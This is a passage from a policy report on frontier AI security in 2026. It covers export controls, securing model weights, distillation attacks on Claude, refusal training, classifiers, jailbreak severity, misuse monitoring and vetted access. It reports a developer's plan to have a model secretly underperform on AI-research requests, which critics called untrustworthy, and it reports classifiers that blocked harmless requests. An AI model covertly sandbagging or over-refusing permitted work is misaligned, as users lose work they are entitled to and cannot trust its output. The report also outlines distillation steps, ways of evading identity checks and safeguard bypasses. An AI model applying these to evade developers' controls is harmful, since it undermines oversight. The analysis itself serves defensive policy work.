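This argument is strongest for a brief emergency stop, and it depends on evidence that the public has not seen. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but that other departments had not reviewed the order. Some suspected that the order was retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing some military uses of its models, but Sacks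 denied any connection.

Critics also worry that foreign customers will stop trusting American suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. They call this a response to the order. The advertising may have been, but training a model takes much longer than a day. A substitute was therefore about to appear anyway, which weakens the case for the order in a different way.

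They also argue that a ban on foreigners denies most engineers at American AI companies access to their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. This overstates the problem, since many of those engineers are now citizens or permanent residents. But the order did apply to those who were neither, when Anthropic needed its staff to repair the safeguards.

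### China's draft controls

China has proposed export controls on models, but they do not cover the access that the American order restricted. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it.

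According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would ban some exports altogether, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

China's draft controls cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a restricted model on servers in China, but might need permission to install the same model in a data centre in Singapore.

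That line makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands, which is how Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times explain the draft. It mostly restricts Chinese companies, whose assets and staff the government can reach. It would do little against misuse, because a foreign hacker could still open an account. It also would not stop distillation, because a rival could keep buying the model's answers.

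The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Anyone could still download Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable on the tasks in Amazon's report.

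## Against whom does securing model weights protect?

Securing model weights matters most against states and organised criminals who want to steal a model they can't build. Export controls on a model also depend on this security, because they are useful only while the developer decides who gets a copy. Securing weights doesn't stop people from misusing a model through an ordinary account or downloading an open-weight one, and it can't stop a competitor from training its own model on the secured model's answers.

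### What a thief gets

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and whoever steals the weights gets the result without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concluded that the thief would then need only the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. After that, the developer has no more control over the copy than over an open-weight model.

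A criminal group could buy or rent the one or two servers needed to run a single copy of a stolen model, but running many agents at once could take thousands of chips. North Korea could therefore give its hackers a stolen model to use but would struggle to offer it to millions of people.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get later versions, so a state that wants to stay level with the developer has to steal again after each major release. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. But the thief would still lack the training data, the code and the people who know how to make the next one.

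### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It sorted attackers into five classes by the size of operation they can mount, and described the level of security needed to stop each class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

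| Level | Attacker it should stop | Largest operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access controls |
| 2 | Professional hacker making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, better encryption, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, checks on staff |
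| 4 | Leading state, standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use |
| 5 | Leading state, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Insiders are in the third class although they have much less money and expertise than a syndicate, because they already have access.

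Cost won't deter a state from stealing model weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year. Even at the full $10 million, such an operation costs a small fraction of what training a leading model costs.

The limits on outgoing data are a good example of how the higher levels work. A hosted model has to send out answers, which are small, but never its weights, which are huge. A server running 200 agents that each write 50 tokens a second sends out about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If the hardware blocks anything faster, copying a 500-gigabyte model through that server takes about 145 days. Copying it through 100 such servers takes only a day and a half, so the developer also has to monitor the data centre as a whole. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while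 others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work. (The same limits would slow a model that tried to copy itself out.)

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". Companies sell access to their models over the internet, and RAND did not believe that standard products could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Level 5 would require new hardware that lets customers use a model without exposing its weights. It would probably also require help from national security agencies.

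The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but much less about the top two. Some believed level 3 was enough against anyone, while others believed no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. They also assume a foreign thief working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect the weights from its own government.

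### What developers have promised

AI companies have adopted RAND's approach of naming the attackers they expect to withstand, and generally leave out the strongest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it committed to stopping criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not states that target Anthropic specifically.

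Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its commitment to protect the weights from insiders, so that it no longer covered employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Those employees are among the people best placed to steal a model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised the change for weakening the requirements.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended RAND's security level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. But level 2 isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

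Developers may not meet these commitments in practice. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Storing weights this way would not meet even level 2.

Level 5 is still a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls, with a target date of 2028 or 2029, and begins with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Until it is reached, a leading state can probably steal a model's weights if it makes them its top priority.

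### Insiders and know-how

The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who had legitimate access and so didn't need a sophisticated hack. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In early 2024, the French company Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer for leaking one of its models. Better encryption wouldn't have prevented either leak.

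Insiders can also take documents. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and software to a personal account.

Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, messages and people's memories. Limiting outgoing data won't stop someone from explaining a training technique in person. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about human sources, including employees who reveal information in casual conversation or at conferences. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords. The main defence is to divide up information so that few people know the whole method, but this makes it harder for researchers to help one another.

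Stolen know-how is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a thief who learned how to train chatbots on human feedback before the method became public. The thief would not have had a finished model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. A criminal group would therefore much rather have the weights, while a Chinese developer might gain more from the methods, especially if they explain how Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

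### Copying a model through its answers

RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways to steal a model, although someone using it never touches the weights. The copier poses as a customer, or pays someone who is one. The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect a large number of questions or tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher model and save its answers, with its reasoning if possible.
3. Discard the bad answers.
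4. Train the student model to reproduce the rest, one token at a time.

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. A hosted model generally returns only text, so an outside copier trains the student to make that text more likely. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the teacher's answer, given the text before it)

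If the student gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability near 1, the loss is near zero. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also describes newer methods in which the teacher gives feedback on the student's own attempts.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also accused one of them, DeepSeek, of using Claude to grade answers. Anthropic (2026) gave much larger numbers in a September threat report.

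| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot, developer of Kimi | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, but US agencies have made similar ones. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also accuse the companies of copying GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

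### How much ability does distillation transfer?

The published experiments have mixed results. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained an open model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models, and reports that the model's score on school-level maths problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3 percent. On a harder maths test, the worked solutions brought the score to between 12 and 16 percent, compared with 11 percent for final answers alone. The starting scores were so low that the model may often have failed to answer in the expected format, in which case some of the gain came from learning the format rather than from better mathematical ability.

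Training on a teacher model's reasoning can make an already well-trained student model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on five maths benchmarks, and in most set-ups this training lowered the student's score. A small student may be unable to learn from reasoning that is too advanced for it.

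The students in these experiments were much smaller than the models Chinese companies are building. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic also found that it can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

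Chinese models' progress doesn't show how much distillation has helped them. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington policy group SCSP, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to US agencies, large-scale distillation was under way throughout 2025. If so, distillation alone did not keep the gap from widening. SCSP notes that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

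Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good test case. The US agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But because of the export-control order in June, Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 came out on 16 July. Data from Fable could have improved the last stages of training, but most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, perhaps including older Claude models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the view that Chinese models advance simply by distillation.

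Distillation also can't replace the computing power needed to build a capable student model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, two companies accused of distilling Claude.

Chip controls can limit how good a student model a company can build, but they hardly affect distillation itself. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 7×10^22 operations, which a thousand H100s could do in about two days. Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because doing it at scale takes advanced chips, is therefore only partly right.

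### What can access checks do?

To stop distillation, a developer has to distinguish accounts that are copying its model from those of ordinary customers. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or some 850 per account, which is easy to notice. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, much like an ordinary user.

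According to Anthropic, many of Moonshot's requests came from ordinary users who thought they were using Kimi, but Moonshot was secretly passing their questions to Claude and keeping at least some of the answers for training.

A well-organised black market helps customers get past identity checks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes sellers who supply foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents. When those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass checks in person. Chinese customers can pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because some sellers also sell customers' recorded conversations to AI companies. A company that buys those records doesn't need an account. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime obtained some of its training data this way.

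Anthropic has responded by showing users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, blocking requests that look like distillation and requiring identification from suspicious accounts. The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. This could make the data less useful without alerting the copier, but customers flagged by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers.

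Safeguards can stop someone from copying a particular ability. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of Fable's safeguards. But Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less well protected. One developer's safeguards may therefore do little more than lead the copier to use a competitor's model.

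Some Chinese companies can get American AI services without hiding who they are. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have military ties, but that list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases rather than sales to the companies.

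Google allows Chinese-owned customers in Singapore and Hong Kong if they accept a ban on distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its rules, and in June it suspended Alibaba-affiliated users over suspected distillation. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere. Its rule is the easiest of the three to apply to an openly owned subsidiary, but it doesn't stop a company from buying through a shell company. Anthropic says MiniMax used one to run its own resale service for Claude and OpenAI models.

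### Is it worth guarding what rivals can copy?

Expensive protection for model weights may be harder to justify if a rival can distil the model or build an equal one within months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Stealing a new frontier model would therefore save a Chinese developer about seven months on average.

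The saving from stealing weights may be shrinking. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, yet K3 arrived five weeks after Fable's release. SCSP scores K3 at 158 on the index and Fable at 163. K3's weights are open, and its 2.8 trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, fit on three eight-chip servers. A thief would now gain very little from stealing Fable for uses where K3 is as good.

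The objection is much weaker for models that the public can't use. A rival can't collect answers from a model that its developer keeps for internal use, and would need to get access through a partner if the model is open only to selected partners. Weight security is then the main barrier. If a developer uses its best model to speed up its own research, that model might be months ahead of anything the developer sells, and a thief would gain that lead as well.

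Theft also gives an attacker more than distillation does. Someone with the weights can run the original model without its filters and train away its refusals, so if Zhipu had stolen Fable's weights, it would not have had to give up on the model's hacking skills. A thief could also use the stolen model as a teacher, with access to its full reasoning and no risk of account bans. And a state with permanent access to a developer's systems can take each new model as soon as it is finished, which would remove the seven-month lag.

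However, strict security slows research and could use up some of the lead it is supposed to protect. Suppose it slows a developer's progress by 10 percent, or about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the security is worth the delay when it prevents a theft that had more than about a one-in-six chance of happening that year. Nobody has measured either the slowdown or the lead well. A developer whose models could help attackers cause mass casualties should accept a longer delay than this calculation supports, because it can't take the weights back once someone has them.

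## Whom does refusal training stop?

If a developer keeps its weights secure, an attacker who wants to use the model needs an account. Refusal training and the other safeguards around a hosted model limit what the attacker can do with it. These safeguards work best on novices and casual misusers, who may give up or have nothing better to use. They slow skilled criminals down and raise their expenses, but do little against a state with a capable model of its own.

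### How a model learns to refuse

A model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon. Developers usually train it to refuse in five steps:

1. People or other AI models write thousands of requests. Some are harmful, some are harmless, and some only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on good replies, which are refusals for the harmful requests and helpful answers for the rest.
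3. The model writes several replies to each of a new set of requests, and human or AI reviewers choose the better reply in each pair.
4. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score replies in a way that predicts the reviewers' choices.
5. The developer trains the main model to write replies that get high scores.

A common formula for the fourth step is:

P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

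If a refusal scores two points more than a harmful answer, the formula gives an 88 percent chance that a reviewer would prefer the refusal.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests will usually refuse those that resemble its training examples, but an unusual one may still get a harmful answer. Training it harder to refuse can make it reject harmless requests too. The model also can't verify who is asking, so it can't tell whether a question about a software flaw comes from the software's owner or a thief.

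### What the other safeguards add

Developers add further safeguards to make up for these weaknesses. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a well-documented example.

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it allows the developer to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The current conversation | Have the model decline |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Block an answer or switch to a weaker model |
| Account checks | The customer's identity and work | Turn a customer away, or relax some limits |
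| Data retention and monitoring | Patterns across many requests | Find misuse afterwards and close accounts |

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A developer can retrain one without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company did this over several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block, and asked experts to comment. Staff then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

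Some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. Anthropic therefore announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to use the data only for safety and to log every time a person viewed it.

Customers objected, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a replacement that lets businesses store the data on cloud systems they control. By default, the customer's own staff will do any human review. That could work well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but less well if the customer is the attacker, although Anthropic's automated checks would still apply. Until the replacement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention, which leaves less evidence for investigating an attack later.

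### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use:** writing exploits, or breaking into a client's systems to test them. Security professionals do this every day, and only their authorisation distinguishes them from criminals.
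- **Low-risk dual use:** finding flaws that other available models can also find.
- **Benign:** debugging, installing updates and fixing known flaws.

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block the first two classes. They also blocked much of the third, and some of the fourth by mistake. A stricter classifier lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic calls these blocked harmless requests the "safety margin", and it deliberately made Fable 5's margin much wider than that of any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from a small error, because a request that only just gets past the classifier is probably low-risk.

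When a classifier flagged a request, the system told the user and passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and most of the people affected were probably innocent. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker, and the classifiers flagged all of those and 5 percent of sessions overall, 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be harmless. Closing all those accounts would be unreasonable, so answering with a weaker model is a sensible compromise.

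Some false alarms were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist who asked Fable "What is protein?" got an answer from the weaker model, though Fable soon answered the same question normally.

Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Fable 5.1 then cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 had about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 and 40 percent fewer biology blocks. If the two cybersecurity reductions multiply, cybersecurity blocks have fallen to about 16 percent of their level before Fable 5.1.

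Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. But more accurate classifiers explain only part of the reduction. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has also allowed people to use Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, which it previously restricted. Fable still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research.

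### How serious is a bypass?

A bypass, or "jailbreak", is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow bypass unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one lets the user work as if the safeguards weren't there. A cyberattack usually has several stages, such as getting in, moving through the network and taking data, so someone with a narrow bypass may get help with only one of them.

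Before Fable 5's launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass for rewards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent Fable harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none of them, even when the tester used 30 publicly known bypass techniques. That is a good result, but the test was easy, because a real attacker can carry on a long conversation and invent new techniques. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal bypass, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find and use that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

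The dispute over the bypass that led to the June export-control order showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious one is. Anthropic has proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

1. **Capability gain:** How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
2. **Breadth:** On how many different tasks or targets does it work?
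3. **Ease of weaponisation:** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the bypass into a working attack?
4. **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

In Anthropic's early draft, reviewers score a bypass on each criterion and add up the scores to get a severity level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other criteria. The bypass in Amazon's report would therefore be at level 0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work.

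The draft illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is a reasonable way to decide which bypass to fix first, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release. As open-weight models improve, the capability gain from any bypass will fall, even though more people can cause the harm. Developers would also often be grading failures of their own products, so governments will want to check the scores themselves.

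### What monitoring has caught, and how late

In known cases of misuse, companies have often caught attackers only after the model had helped them. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed a cyber-espionage campaign by a suspected Chinese state group, then spent ten days tracing it and closing accounts. The group had tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

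Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state groups, criminals, spyware companies and state propaganda institutions. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that one group had targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Its activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had already compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers to redirect travellers to servers they controlled.

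Vicens and Baptista (2026) report in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic also broke up attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons. Basu (2026) reports in *Anthropic report* that an operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target US naval forces.

In each of these cases, monitoring caught the misuse, but the safeguards that should have blocked the requests at least partly failed. Monitoring can be slow even when the volume of requests is enormous, as in Alibaba's alleged copying operation, which went on for months. Outsiders also can't tell what share of misuse the company catches because, as Martin notes, the September report gives no broader figures on its scale.

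Only one case of misuse in the report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. In the other cases, attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is encouraging, but Fable was publicly available for only about two of the nine months, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic found. Since Fable passes flagged requests to an Opus model, its extra safeguards mainly restrict access to abilities that Opus lacks.

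**Criminals.** Safeguards can make a skilled criminal's work slower and less reliable. A criminal whose request is blocked has to reword it or change models, and one whose account is closed has to find another identity and means of payment. But much of a criminal's work looks like ordinary computer administration. Anthropic is less worried about mass-produced exploits than about attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, at every stage of an attack. Even a classifier that blocked every exploit would miss a lot of that work. A criminal who finds Claude too restrictive can also try another company's model or run an open-weight one.

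**States.** China's intelligence services can use Chinese models. Russia's can run open-weight models on their own servers, where no foreign company can monitor their use. For either country's services, losing a Claude account probably means using a somewhat weaker or less convenient tool.

Monitoring can still help against spies who choose to use a foreign company's model. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. According to Martin, it also published technical traces of several campaigns, which security teams can use to look for the same hackers on their networks. Refusing the hackers' requests would not have given their victims this information. But publishing such details may also persuade the next group to use a model that nobody monitors.

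### Can safeguards stop a novice?

In 2025, safeguards often didn't work against novices, the group they should work best against because novices have fewer alternatives and are less able to correct a bad answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Those with AI access could use several leading models and compare the answers. Most participants (89.6 percent) reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the safeguards.

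That figure probably overstates how easily a novice could get help with a weapon. Some participants had experience testing or prompting AI models, and the problems came from biology benchmarks rather than a real weapons project. The figure also predates Fable 5's much broader biology classifier by about a year. But the GAO investigators succeeded with four popular chatbots in spring 2026, so patience was still enough to defeat some companies' safeguards.

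### How much would the withheld answers help?

Refusing a dangerous request prevents harm only if the answer would have helped the person asking. The best direct evidence on laboratory biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a randomized trial of 153 novices. Half of the participants had access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus common in gene therapy.

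The main test was whether people could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't have caused the lack of improvement by blocking questions.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. About 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74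 to 2.62.

One explanation for the poor results is that chatbots can't teach manual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But a later study of the same trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was also to blame. It examined how participants with AI did the DNA task, which began with choosing the right fragments from a collection. Of the 60 who requested materials, only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

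Choosing the fragments and method is done at a computer, and the mid-2025 models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the 2025 trial is not evidence that a 2026 model gives novices little help.

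Developers now consider the risk greater. In August 2026, Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not get elsewhere. Its published evidence includes a task in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without any training for that task. This is worrying, but the task doesn't measure what a person could build with the model's help.

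The trial and Anthropic's judgement also largely concern different people. Hong and colleagues tested novices. Anthropic widened its biology restrictions partly out of concern about well-resourced actors, including states that probably have biological weapons programmes. These actors already have the laboratories and staff to use good advice. They can also disguise a weapons project as medical research, so Anthropic blocks all professional biology instead of trying to guess each user's intentions. The restrictions could deny these actors Fable's extra abilities until they have a comparable model of their own.

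### Vetted access

Blocking a whole field also blocks the people who do legitimate work in it. Anthropic therefore offers Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, to organisations it has checked. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through one of two verification programmes. Approval for one field doesn't remove every safeguard. When Anthropic introduced the life-sciences programme with Mythos 5.1, it kept all the safeguards unrelated to biology.

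Vetted access lets a developer judge the customer as well as the request. A hospital and a terrorist group might ask the same question about a pathogen, but they can't show the same employer, laboratory and publications. The check still depends on the approved customer's own security, because a spy on its staff or a hacker with a stolen password can use the same account.

It also favours organisations that are easy to check. When Mythos 5.1 was released, only a set of US organisations had access, and Anthropic was still working with the US government to admit others. A small foreign laboratory or an independent security researcher may be just as trustworthy as a large American company but have more trouble proving it.

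Access can benefit defenders considerably. Pogorelec reports that in a test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The difference may be larger for new flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery results.

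Anthropic also offers some of this ability without direct access to the model. Its business customers, including those outside the verification programme, can use Claude Security, which runs Mythos 5.2 to scan code for vulnerabilities and track repairs. This gives defenders the ability they need most and makes it harder to use the model for the other steps of an attack. A dishonest customer might still use the product to scan somebody else's public code.

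### What refusals cost researchers

People outside the programmes have more limited access. Security researchers complained that Fable's safeguards hindered legitimate work even before Anthropic tightened them in June, according to Recorded Future. Biologists and chemists who bought Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists still could not use Fable for professional research and had to use Opus models instead. Delayed vaccines and unrepaired security flaws are also harms, although they are much harder to count than blocked attacks.

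The strongest complaints came from AI researchers. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable less effective at helping users develop frontier language models, without telling them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that secretly becomes less capable can't be trusted. Other critics said that academics couldn't test Fable properly under this plan.

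Anthropic gave way within two days and began openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8. The advantage of a hidden limit is that an attacker can't easily tell when a bypass has failed. But it can also mislead an honest researcher, who may spend weeks looking for a mistake in an experiment when the safeguard caused the bad result.

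## Whom does licensing AI developers bind?

Anthropic decided for itself how strict Fable 5's safeguards would be, and later relaxed them. Developer licensing would give a government a say in such decisions. It works on companies that the government can identify, fine and shut out of its market, so it is suited to preventing harm caused by a developer's own carelessness, haste or secrecy. It has no direct effect on criminals, foreign developers without local customers, or people using models that have already been released. Most current laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose what they are doing but don't require a licence to do it.

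### Four rules with one name

People use "licensing" for at least four different rules:

1. **Permission to train.** A developer needs approval before it starts a large training run. If the government refuses, there is no model to steal or misuse.
2. **Permission to release.** A developer needs approval before anyone else can use the model. By then the weights exist, and the developer may already be using the model for its own research.
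3. **Registration and reporting.** A developer tells the government who it is, publishes its safety plans and reports serious incidents. The government can't refuse.
4. **Customer checks.** A company that rents out chips has to find out who its customers are, and may have to report some or turn them away.

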